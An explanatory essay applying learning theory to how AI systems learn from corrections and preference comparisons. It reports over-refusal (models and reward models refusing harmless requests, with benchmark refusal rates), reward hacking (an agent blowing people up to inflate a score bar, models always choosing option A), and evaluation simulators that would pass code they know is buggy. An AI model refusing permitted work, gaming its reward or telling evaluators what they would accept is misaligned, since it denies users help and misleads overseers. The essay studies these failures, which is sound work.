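Suppose developers rank 1,000 requests from least to most dangerous, and want a system to refuse every request from some point in the ranking onwards. The refusals could start at any of the 1,000 requests, or there could be none, so there are 1,001 possibilities. The system can find the right one with ten questions if it always asks about a request in the middle of the remaining range, because each answer rules out about half the possibilities. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares this with learning the same kind of threshold from random labels.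 The error is roughly 1/*n* after *n* random labels, and about 1/2ⁿ after *n* well-chosen questions. With ten labels, choosing the questions well reduces the error from about 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that exactly one of the 1,000 requests is unacceptable, and it could be any of them. There are 1,000 possible concepts, almost the same number as before. But if the system asks about a request and learns that it is acceptable, it eliminates only one concept. In the worst case it needs 999 questions, or *N* − 1 for *N* requests. Someone who already knows the exception can point it out with a single labelled example.

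*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) introduced the *teaching dimension* to measure how much a helpful teacher can achieve. For a single concept, it is the smallest number of labelled examples that rules out every other concept in the class. For a whole class, it is the number that the hardest concept requires. A threshold needs two examples, one on each side of the boundary. A learner that asks its own questions cannot be guaranteed to need fewer examples than the teaching dimension, because a teacher could have shown it the same cases.

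| What the learner knows about 1,000 requests | Possible concepts | Questions needed at worst | Examples needed from a teacher at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unacceptable ones all come after some point in a ranking | 1,001 | 10 | 2 |
| Exactly one is unacceptable | 1,000 | 999 | 1 |
| At most one is unacceptable | 1,001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last row adds one concept, that all the requests are acceptable. This raises the teaching dimension from 1 to 1,000, because the teacher has to show every request to rule out an exception. A trainer can therefore correct a known fault with one example, but would need many examples to show that no other faults exist.

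A teacher also has to find the exception. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin studied several kinds of question, including *equivalence queries*, in which the learner proposes a whole concept and receives either confirmation or a case the proposal gets wrong. A learner that proposes "all 1,000 requests are acceptable" learns the exception immediately. People who look for failures in a chatbot supply this kind of answer. They do the searching instead of the learner, and may still have to check all 1,000 requests to confirm that a proposal has no faults.

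These counts assume a learner that rules out only the concepts that don't fit its examples. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that modern machine learning systems instead pick one concept, using a rule that balances fit to the data against other preferences. The number of examples they need depends on that rule. One labelled exception might barely change such a system, or it might change how the system treats many similar requests.

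### Random checks

A learner can get by with far fewer labels if it only has to be right about nearly all the cases it will meet. Leslie Valiant developed this approach, and the concepts it produces are "probably approximately correct". Suppose a learner can consider 2²⁰ concepts, about a million, including the intended one. It gets truthful labels for cases drawn at random from those it will later face, and picks any concept that fits them all. The number of labels that gives 99 per cent confidence of an error rate no higher than 1 per cent follows in three steps:

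1. A concept that is wrong about more than 1 per cent of cases agrees with any one random label less than 99 per cent of the time. It agrees with all *m* labels with a probability below 0.99^m, which is less than e^(−0.01*m*).
2. There are fewer than 2²⁰ such concepts, so the chance that even one of them fits all the labels is below 2²⁰ × e^(−0.01*m*).
3. This is no more than 1 per cent if *m* is at least 100 × (20 ln 2 + ln 100), which comes to about 1,850.

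In general, the number of labels is (1/ε)(ln *H* + ln(1/δ)), where ε is the allowed error rate, *H* is the number of concepts and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Doubling the number of concepts adds only 69 labels in this example. The formula doesn't depend on the total number of cases, so a system that will face a billion requests needs the same 1,850 labels as one that will face a million.

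Even with this guarantee, an error rate of 1 per cent means 10,000 errors in a million requests, and these may all be of one kind. The guarantee also holds only while requests keep coming from the same source. Suppose a system mishandles every request written in a certain code, and one in 10,000 requests during training uses that code. 1,850 random checks have an 83 per cent chance of missing them all. If people discover the weakness after release and a fifth of requests start to use the code, the error rate rises to 20 per cent.

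The formula is also of little use for large neural networks. A reward model with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has up to 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings. If each counts as a separate concept, the formula gives more than a trillion labels, far more than anyone could collect from people. That number is always enough, but a particular learner may need far fewer. If the learner assigns each concept a weight before it sees any labels, and the weights add up to 1, then ln(1/weight) can replace ln *H* for each concept. A concept with a weight of one in a million again needs about 1,850 labels, however many other concepts there are. The number of corrections a system needs therefore depends heavily on how much weight it gave the intended concept before the corrections began.

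### What the theorems assume

The assumptions behind these theorems overstate what real systems can learn in some ways and understate it in others. Assuming that the hypothesis class always contains the intended concept is too optimistic. If a system cannot represent harm as its trainers understand it, and it learns by naming the first concept that fits, it will keep discarding candidates and never settle on one.

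Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, dropped this assumption for learners that see random positive examples. They asked the learner to find a concept that covers as large a share of the examples as any other in its class. If a best concept exists, the learner's expected shortfall shrinks almost exponentially as it sees more examples. But this standard does not penalise a concept for being too wide, so a learner whose class includes "everything" can meet it by always naming "everything". Producing new correct cases is harder, because for any method there is some source of examples on which it fails nearly every time, at infinitely many sample sizes.

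Assuming that every label is true is also optimistic. With the first-fit method, one false label can permanently eliminate the intended concept. A learner can avoid this by tolerating a few mismatches, which takes few extra examples when the list of candidates is finite. With five false examples and ten candidates, Butoi and Cotterell's formula adds at most 50 to the number of examples guaranteed to be enough. Li and colleagues found that pairs can be even more robust. When the concept has exactly one exception, a learner that counts how many pairs leave out each case will find the exception despite any finite number of false pairs.

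If the number of false pairs keeps growing, however slowly, a hostile presenter can make any two concepts indistinguishable. Human errors also have no fixed limit, since raters keep making mistakes for as long as they rate. But raters are usually not hostile, and when several people label the same case, their occasional random slips tend to cancel out, though shared mistakes do not. If most raters prefer confident answers to accurate ones, more ratings will only make the system better at learning that preference.

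Gold's theorem is too pessimistic because it lets the presenter choose the worst possible order. Johnson compares it to Gödel's theorem, which shows that no calculator can establish every truth of arithmetic but causes no trouble for people who use calculators. The sequences that defeat a learner may never occur in a normal childhood. This is only partly reassuring for AI systems, because some users deliberately search for the cases that a system gets wrong. Drawing the examples at random does not remove the difficulty by itself. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju cite a proof that if a learner can identify a class from random positive examples, whatever the probability of each case, the class is also identifiable in Gold's setting. Random examples make more classes identifiable only when the learner knows something about those probabilities, as it did with the three dogs.

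The theorems are too strict in demanding exact success, because a child needs to learn only something close enough to her parents' language. They are also too lenient, because Gold's learner has unlimited time and a child has only a few years. Johnson cites an estimate that children need about 4.3 million sentences. Any fixed limit on the number of sentences would make most classes of languages unidentifiable, because a presenter could show only sentences that two of the languages share until the limit was reached.

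Allowing occasional errors does not always make the task possible. Panigrahi and colleagues let a learner keep making mistakes indefinitely if the error rate stays below a set limit. Some classes become generatable at an error rate of, say, 10 per cent but not at any lower rate, and for one class a presenter can prevent the learner from producing a single correct case. These classes are all uncountable, so they include concepts with no finite description and may have little bearing on practice.

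A learner that identifies a concept in the limit also cannot know that it has done so. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes tasks in which evidence can only expose a wrong answer from tasks in which a checker can immediately confirm a right one. A compiler, for example, can confirm that a program obeys the rules of its language. Developers have no such check for honesty or harm, so they could not tell from their corrections alone whether they had pinned down the intended concept.

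## What preference comparisons settle and what they leave open

Most theorems about learning from corrections assume labels, but preference learning uses comparisons. A rater who prefers one answer to another may find both acceptable or both harmful. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that her choice shows only which answer she preferred.

### Scores and the gaps between them

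*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, as the standard formula for predicting raters' choices. Under this model, raters prefer an answer that scores *d* points higher than another with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), so only the difference between the scores matters. They prefer an answer with a one-point lead 73 per cent of the time, whether the scores are 3 and 2 or 103 and 102.

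Suppose raters compare four answers to a factual question, A to D, judging each of the six pairs thousands of times. The table gives two reward functions, which are rules for scoring answers. One rewards accuracy and the other rewards citations, but both predict the same result for every pair.

| Answer | Score for accuracy | Score for citations |
|---|---|---|
| A: right, clear, cites a source | 3 | 4 |
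| B: right, rambling, cites a source | 2 | 3 |
| C: wrong, clear, cites nothing | 1 | 2 |
| D: wrong, rambling, cites nothing | 0 | 1 |
| E: wrong, rambling, cites two invented sources | −1 | 5 |

Nobody has compared E with any of the other four answers. It has the lowest accuracy score of the five and the highest citation score, so a system trained on the citation scores would learn to invent sources. A few comparisons between A and E would show whether raters care about accuracy or citations, because A should win 98 per cent of them if raters care about accuracy and only 27 per cent if they care about citations.

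The citation scores for A to D are also one point higher than the accuracy scores. This difference is harmless because, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, adding an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best behaviour. Since any such amount can be added, zero has no special meaning on the scale. Developers cannot treat every answer with a negative score as harmful, because the comparisons contain no information about where harm begins.

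In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much of a reward function different kinds of data can determine. They counted ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same behaviour. They studied agents that act over many steps and assumed unlimited data. If raters compare every possible stretch of behaviour and make mistakes exactly as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, their choices determine the reward for everything that can happen in the agent's environment. If they compare only complete runs, the data leave open how the reward is spread over the steps, but only in ways that change every run's total reward by the same amount.

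Raters who never made mistakes would provide less information. A 73 per cent win rate implies a gap of one point, whereas a rater who always picks the better outcome reveals only the order. Suppose three outcomes are worth either 0, 1 and 3 points or 0, 2 and 3 points. The order is the same, but the best behaviour can differ. If an agent must choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst, it should gamble in the first case (1.5 points against 1) and take the middle outcome in the second (2 against 1.5). Skalse and colleagues stress that noisy comparisons avoid this ambiguity only if the noise follows the formula. Real raters also choose wrongly because they are tired or careless, which makes gaps look smaller than they are.

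Preference comparisons can in principle determine almost everything that matters about a reward function. They still support premise 1, that several concepts fit after a limited number of corrections, mainly because people make so few comparisons. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgements, for systems that may serve billions of people. Each comparison is also ambiguous, since the two answers usually differ in several ways at once. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* describes one public collection in which the two answers are different replies to the same Reddit post.

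Actual reward models disagree much as the two in the table do. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that 25 reward models performed about equally well on familiar data but disagreed on unfamiliar data. They disagreed more if they were built from language models that came from separate pretraining runs. The disagreement also tended to grow as developers trained a system on one of them. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes systems trained to put heavy weight on harmlessness that refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" One reward model for harmlessness rewarded the refusal, while another penalised it. This is a single example, and the two reward models may have learned from different comparisons.

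Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference comparisons, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model ranked versions of "Love" highest and the Llama-based model ranked versions of "Freedom" highest. Among ten leading reward models, those based on Gemma had an average of five words about relationships in their top ten and none about individual achievement or freedom, while those based on Llama averaged 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement or freedom. The difference reappeared and proved durable when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings.

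These results show that a learner's bias still affects its scores after many comparisons. They do not show that reward models favour wrong concepts, since neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a mistake. The bias changes with the choice of starting model, which is some evidence for Premise 3, that nothing in the learner *reliably* favours the intended concept.

### How a small error becomes a large one

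A reward model can be almost perfect on average, and a system trained on it can still do much worse than if it had been trained directly on the true reward. This shortfall is called *regret*. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows how regret can be large even when the reward model's errors are small, using a model that reduces to the following example.

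Suppose a chatbot gives good answers 99.9 per cent of the time and bad ones 0.1 per cent. A good answer is worth 0 points and a bad one −1, but the reward model mistakenly scores bad answers +1. Its average error on the chatbot's answers is only 0.002 points, and it would typically score just one in 1,000 random answers wrongly. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × score) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A higher β puts more weight on the score and less on staying close to the original system. Bad answers rise to 0.3 per cent of the total with β = 1, 13 per cent with β = 5 and 96 per cent with β = 10.

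Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that regret is at most (β/2) × *C* × *V*. Here *V* is the variance of the reward model's error on the answers that people labelled. *C*, the coverage factor, is roughly the largest number of times by which any answer is more common after training than it was among the labelled answers. (Strictly, it also takes in systems part-way between the trained one and the ideal one, and regret includes a charge for moving away from the original system.)

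In the example with β = 10, labels on the original chatbot's answers give a *V* of 0.004. But *C* is 957, because the share of bad answers has risen from 0.1 to 95.7 per cent. The formula therefore allows a regret of about 19 points, which is no reassurance when a bad answer loses only one point. If half the labelled answers had been bad, *C* would have been 2, and the same small *V* would have guaranteed a regret of no more than 0.04.

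A low average error therefore guarantees low regret only if the labelled answers resemble those the system will give after training, or if training changes the system very little. This supports premise 2, that the untested cases differ systematically from the tested ones. In the example, training itself produces the difference by making the answers that the reward model overrates more common. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes what usually happens. As developers train a system on a fixed reward model, its answers improve by human standards for a while and then often get worse, even though their scores keep rising. This is called overoptimisation, and larger reward models and more comparisons reduce it.

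### Comparing the system's latest answers

The obvious remedy is to have people compare the answers the system gives after training, retrain the reward model, and repeat. In the example with β = 10, 96 per cent of the new answers are bad, so the first few comparisons would reveal the fault that 1,000 random checks on the original system might have missed.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why collecting new comparisons after each update can work so well. Each round moves the system closer to the behaviour people want, so its next answers are more informative about that behaviour. They prove that a learner needs a number of fresh comparisons proportional to *K* ln(1/ε) to reduce its error to ε, where *K* measures how poorly answers from systems near the starting point cover the behaviour people want. In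 the worst case, a learner that uses only comparisons of the original system's answers needs a number proportional to *K*/ε². For an error of 0.01, ignoring constant factors, that is about 4.6*K* comparisons against 10,000*K*.

The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already has. *K* also appears in both results. Every round must be large enough to overcome the poor coverage at the start, and *K* can grow exponentially with the distance between the original system and the desired one. Refining a behaviour takes far fewer fresh comparisons than fixed ones, but people may still need a great many to find good behaviour that the original system rarely shows.

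Bad behaviour can be just as hard to find if people look only at the original system's output. Dandapanthula and colleagues extend their model to many different bad answers. If 100 of them together make up 0.1 per cent of that output and β = 10, even 71,000 labels on it leave at least a 95 per cent chance that the trained system will give bad answers more than 70 per cent of the time. About 1,500 labels would be enough to correct all 100 with 95 per cent confidence if people labelled answers from what the paper calls the *envelope*, a mixture that covers every system training might produce if the true reward is not too far from the reward model's scores. In practice, developers can train a trial system on the current reward model, sample its answers and keep a larger share of the rarer ones.

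The contrast is so large partly because a label in this model corrects only the exact answer it is attached to. In a real reward model, a label on one invented citation might also lower the scores of others. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that the method also depends on the true reward being close to the reward model's scores, which developers usually cannot verify. Still, in their experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, labels on envelope answers reduced the system's exploitation of faults in the reward model, whereas labels on the original system's answers did not.

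Wolf and colleagues tested how far repeated rounds of comparison help. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human raters, so they could measure true quality exactly. In each of four rounds, a much smaller system answered 1,000 instructions, the stand-in compared its answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then the system. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round. After one round, a system trained far from its starting point had negative true scores. After four rounds, systems restarted from the original each round still had positive scores at the same distance.

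However, the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four with every method the researchers tried. Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest, presumably because it can otherwise lose what it learned about earlier answers. Restarting the system from its original state also helped, since a system trained further from its latest version did not recover from overoptimisation in earlier rounds. We cannot tell from four rounds with small models whether the remaining overoptimisation would persist in larger systems with many more comparisons.

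Fresh comparisons thus considerably weaken the case for premise 2 when training has changed the system's answers. They help less when people start asking different things, because raters see only answers to prompts that developers have collected. They also cannot correct raters' errors. Wolf and colleagues excluded such errors by treating the stand-in's judgements as the truth.

### What is true and what a rater would accept

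If raters don't check sources, they may prefer answer E, which has invented sources, to answer A, and more comparisons will only strengthen the case for the citation scores. But even if raters have judged every case correctly, their comparisons fit both "what is true" and "what a rater would judge to be true" as concepts of a good answer, because the two pick out the same answers wherever raters judge correctly.

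Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem informally in a 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Friedl, Ward and colleagues credit them and formalize the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). A fact is *latent* for the people asking about it if they cannot observe it directly. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it states what the system considers most likely. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. An *evaluation simulator* is a system that gives whatever answer its evaluator would consider correct.

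In one of their examples, developers train a system to say whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer checks its answers. During training the engineer is always right. Later the system meets code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may have produced an evaluation simulator, which would pass such code, instead of an honest system. The argument has four steps:

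1. During training the engineer is always right, so reporting the truth and predicting the engineer's verdict call for exactly the same answers.
2. A system that skilfully predicts the engineer's verdict therefore earns the highest possible reward throughout training.
3. If the training method is indifferent between systems that earn the highest possible reward, it may produce this one.
4. When the system meets a bug that the engineer would miss, it will say that the code is correct, even if it has found the bug.

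The conclusion is stronger if the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training. Suppose he checks 1,000 pieces of code and wrongly passes all 20 that contain a particular bug. An honest system that recognises the bug will agree with him 980 times, while an evaluation simulator will agree all 1,000 times. Friedl and colleagues prove that in such cases every system that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes do less damage because no system could predict which 20 verdicts the engineer would reverse, so telling the truth would remain the best way to match him.

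The theorem about a perfect engineer shows that an evaluation simulator is possible, but not that it is likely. There are two ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. One is to have an evaluator who is right in every situation the system could meet. Better tools help by making latent facts observable. For example, astronomers had to infer Neptune's existence from the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. But the theorem still applies if the evaluator would err in even one situation outside training.

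The other way out is a training method that is not indifferent between honest systems and evaluation simulators. Developers might examine a system's internal workings as well as its answers, or honesty might be easier to learn. Friedl and colleagues state in their abstract that no feedback-based method that depends only on behaviour can be certain to produce an honest system. Their theorem is narrower, because a method could use only behaviour and still favour honesty through the learner's bias. However, they count a method as indifferent if, as far as the developers know, it might produce either kind of system. A helpful bias would therefore give developers certainty only if they knew about it.

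The argument supports premise 1, since two concepts fit every label even when all the labels are right. It also supports premise 2, because the concepts differ in exactly the cases where people cannot recognise errors. But it assumes something close to premise 3, namely that developers have no reason to expect one kind of system over the other, so it does not support that premise.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, such as "this code is correct". Their mathematics therefore doesn't cover a system that represents the world in terms people lack. With such a system, it may be unclear what an honest answer to some of people's questions would be.

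### When raters disagree

Everything so far assumes one intended concept, but raters often disagree, and a single reward model has to combine their judgements. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that such a model cannot distinguish cases where all raters agree from cases where they are evenly split. That is too strong in general, because unanimous votes for one answer produce a wide gap in scores and an even split produces none. It holds when raters agree that two answers are equally good, because each rater then picks more or less at random, and the votes split as evenly as they would between two camps with firm and opposite views.

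Combining judgements can also produce a view that nobody holds. Suppose 60 per cent of raters would score a blunt answer two points above a tactful one, and the other 40 per cent would score it two points below. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the blunt answer wins 58 per cent of the comparisons. The reward model therefore scores it only 0.3 points higher, as if bluntness hardly mattered, although it matters a good deal to every rater.

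Sometimes no set of scores can represent the majority's choices. Suppose three raters rank a brief answer, a detailed one and a cautious one as follows:

- Rater 1: brief, detailed, cautious
- Rater 2: detailed, cautious, brief
- Rater 3: cautious, brief, detailed

Two of the three prefer the brief answer to the detailed one, two prefer the detailed answer to the cautious one, and two prefer the cautious answer to the brief one. If developers compare only brief with detailed and detailed with cautious, the Bradley–Terry model will predict that the brief answer beats the cautious one 80 per cent of the time, when it would actually win only a third of the time. If they make all three comparisons equally often, the model will give all the answers the same score.

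*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a reward model's scores depend on which answers people compared, even with unlimited data, much as a chess player's rating depends on the opponents. It proposes training a model to predict the winner of each pair without scoring each answer. With enough data, such a model could represent all three majorities correctly. Developers still couldn't use it to determine which answer the system ought to give, since each of the three loses to another.

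A child who uses the word "dog" differently from the adults around her is wrong, because their usage determines what the word means. When raters disagree about whether a joke is harmful, there may be no such authority to decide who is right. The intended concept could be the one in the developers' written instructions, in which case raters who depart from it are mistaken. It could be whatever most raters accept, although majority choices may not be consistent. Or each user could have their own intended concept, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* recommends.

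Learning a separate concept for each user works well for matters of taste, such as how blunt an answer should be, but less well for harm, because someone asking for help with an attack should not get to decide whether it is harmful. It also makes corrections sparser, since a hundred thousand comparisons spread across a hundred thousand users is only one each. Developers who want a single concept can still record each rater's judgements separately, see where raters disagree, and decide those cases deliberately instead of letting whichever group supplied more comparisons decide them.

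## Wrong concepts that survive correction in AI systems

A system can follow a proxy concept even when its developers agree on what they want and reward it correctly every time. The video-game agent that had always found its coin at the end of a level still ran there after the coin had moved. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also reports that agents became much better at going for the coin wherever it was when it was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within only the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to later collect it from any part of a level.

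Some proxies are harder to correct, and can survive some contrary evidence if following them still usually leads to reward. In one of the original experiments, agents learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and they still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese's position vary within a small region around the corner during training. The corner no longer predicted the position exactly, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

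Success rates can also hide a proxy, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. When the coin was moved, the agent got it in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

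### Rescuing people or moving the score bar

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, followed an error and its correction in a simple 2026 game called "Humans". People enter the screen from the left, and the player has to get them off the right side before they expire. The player can make the leading person drill through an obstacle, or blow that person up, which clears some obstacles but also kills anyone nearby. Each rescue lengthens a yellow score bar at the top of the screen. Each explosion brings up a large yellow frowning face to remind human players that they have made a mistake.

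Armstrong gave a learning system recordings of good play in which every rescue was labelled. From the frames just before and after each rescue, the system learned a reward function that identified rescues almost perfectly in new recordings. But the function mostly detected a bar that grew with each rescue. When Armstrong edited the frames so that the bar grew but nobody escaped, the function counted them as a success far more often than frames in which someone escaped but the bar stayed still.

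The frowning face covered the bar with yellow, so it scored even higher than a rescue. An agent trained on this reward learned to blow people up one after another.

The correction needed no further human labels:

1. The system collected the frames that scored highest when the agent played, and compared them with the labelled rescues. A classifier learned to tell the two apart almost immediately, though it took longer to tell one set of levels from another.
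2. This difference did not prove that anything was wrong, since the agent might have found a new way to save people. The system nevertheless worked out what the reward would be if the agent's high-scoring frames were failures, by adding them to the training data as negative examples.
3. A new agent trained on the revised reward drilled constantly, which is close to the best way to play. Its high-scoring frames were hard to distinguish from the labelled rescues.

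The system could also hedge between the two rewards by maximising the lower one, so that an action had to score well on both. Agents that did this also saved nearly everyone.

A reader who commented on the experiment reran it to find out what the revised reward had learned. The reader scored frames in which the bar's movement and the rescue did not occur together, first using the exploited frames as negative examples and then using *counterfactual examples* instead. These are constructed cases that change one feature and keep the rest. Here they were rescues with the bar held still, which the reader labelled as successes.

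| Test frame | Right score | Effect of negative examples | Effect of counterfactual successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bar grows but nobody escapes | Low | 0.578 to 0.597 | 0.516 to 0.191 |
| Somebody escapes but the bar stays still | High | Stayed near 0 | Rose above 0 |

The negative examples stopped the explosions but left the reliance on the bar almost unchanged, even with as many as 720 of them. As few as 40 counterfactual successes reduced it, even though none showed the bar growing without a rescue. The reader's explanation is that every rescue in the game moves the bar, so play can't produce a rescue without moving the bar. Negative examples from play can rule out the frowning face, but they fit "the bar grows and there is no face" and "somebody escapes" equally well.

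One toy game and a forum comment are thin evidence for the exact figures, but the explanation is more general because it depends only on which cases the learner can see. A correction *removes an error* if the system stops making the mistake, but the system has *acquired the concept* only if it also gets other cases right where the intended concept and its proxies disagree. Similarly, a child may stop calling horses "dog" but still call goats that.

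The difference hardly matters in ordinary play, because the revised reward leads to nearly perfect behaviour. But if a designer removed the score bar, the revised reward would probably miss most rescues.

### A habit learned from correct answers

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) planted a proxy in language models and then tried to train it out. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions where option A was always right. They rewarded the models for choosing the right option, so every reward was accurate, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the right answer in a random position.

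Many of the models learned to choose A. An 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama fell from 82 to 31 per cent correct and chose A 94 per cent of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models received the same rewards but mostly kept solving the problems. Size does not fully explain the difference, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was much less affected than the Llama model of similar size.

Some models could still do the maths. In one problem, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but it answered A. Mishra and colleagues used another language model to count the cases in which a model's reasoning supported the right answer but it chose a wrong option. They then trained the models for 200 more steps with the right answers shuffled, and counted these cases again.

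| Model | Trained only on shuffled answers | Trained with the answer always at A | After 200 steps of corrective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 6% | 66% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2% | 29% | 11% |

The 3-billion-parameter model, which had the worst problem, recovered almost completely, but the smaller Qwen model kept more than half of its errors. Under a stricter count, which required the right number at the end of the reasoning, the figures were lower, and the smaller model had still recovered only partly.

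The habit was harder to remove outside maths. Mishra and colleagues gave the models 50 questions on subjects such as biology, chemistry and management. After the biased training, the smallest model in the table chose A for 72 to 80 per cent of them across its three runs. In two of those runs, it still chose A for about 84 per cent after the corrective training.

They also asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. When killing was option A, the same small model chose it 4 per cent of the time before the biased training, 84 per cent after it, and still 70 per cent after the corrective training. When killing was option B, the model never chose it, so the biased training had not taught it to prefer killing. These figures come from one question asked 50 times, so the drop from 84 to 70 per cent could easily be due to chance. Most of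 the larger models hardly ever chose the harmful option.

The recovery may have been incomplete because 200 steps were too few, in which case more of the same training would have removed the habit everywhere. Or the model may have learned something like "choose A, except in maths", which agrees with every correction it received. Developers who tested it only on maths could not tell whether it had lost the habit or learned this exception.

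### Goals left over from earlier training

Companies train most AI systems in several stages, so a correction reaches a system that earlier stages have already shaped. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how earlier goals affect later ones. They trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, in small mazes. They trained 12 agents on a single goal and 96 on a first goal followed by a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

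Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often for about 90 per cent of the pairs they had held back. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Colour mattered more for an agent in the earlier maze experiments, which had trained to reach a yellow line and chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Agents that learn from images may therefore have strong biases that differ between agents, which makes it hard to predict which proxy a new agent will adopt.

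Agents with two goals continued to value features of the first after they had learned the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum is high enough for the agent to pursue the goal reliably. A simplified version, with every feature equally easy to learn and a target of 4 points, works like this:

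1. The agent trains on a red cross. "Red" and "cross" each rise from 0 to 2.
2. It then trains on a red ring, which is already worth 2 points because it is red. Only 2 points are missing, so "red" rises to 3 and "ring" to 1.
3. "Cross" is still worth 2, because nothing in the second stage changed it.
4. The agent now meets both objects in one maze. The red cross is worth 5 points and the red ring 4, so it heads for the cross about 73 per cent of the time.

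In this example, the agent performs perfectly in the second stage and still prefers its old goal. The second stage never penalised it for pursuing a cross, because that stage contained no crosses. If the two goals had shared no feature, "ring" would have risen to 2. Brown and Young observed the same pattern in their real agents, which valued the second goal's new feature much less when that goal shared a feature with the first.

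Their full model, which allows for differences between features, predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives they tried. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order probably accounts for only a small part of the differences between agents. They trained each agent once, with one type of network and only in mazes. Language models may behave differently, but they are also trained in later stages that leave many of the behaviors they learned earlier untested.

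### Refusing harmless requests

A chatbot that refuses to explain how to kill a computer process makes much the same mistake as a child who calls a horse "dog". Researchers call the chatbot's mistake *over-refusal* and measure it with harmless requests that look harmful. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google several collections of these requests in August 2026, along with requests that really were harmful.

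| Collection | Type of request | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Harmless | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | Harmless | 15.2% | 45.2% |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful | 80.8% | 97.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 59.7% | 98.4% |

XSTest has been public since 2023, and the models now get nearly all of it right. They still refuse many requests in the newer collections, as one would expect if developers had corrected the familiar mistakes without teaching the whole concept. But the newer collections are also difficult by design. Language models wrote and checked the requests in OR-Bench, so some of those labeled harmless may not be entirely harmless.

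The table counts only refusals the models wrote themselves. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2 per cent of OR-Bench-Hard, but a separate filter blocked another 17.4 per cent before the model could answer. Such blocks may be deliberate, in which case they do not necessarily show that the company misunderstood what is harmful. For example, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the cybersecurity filters on a later model, Fable 5.1, and accepted that they would stop some harmless uses.

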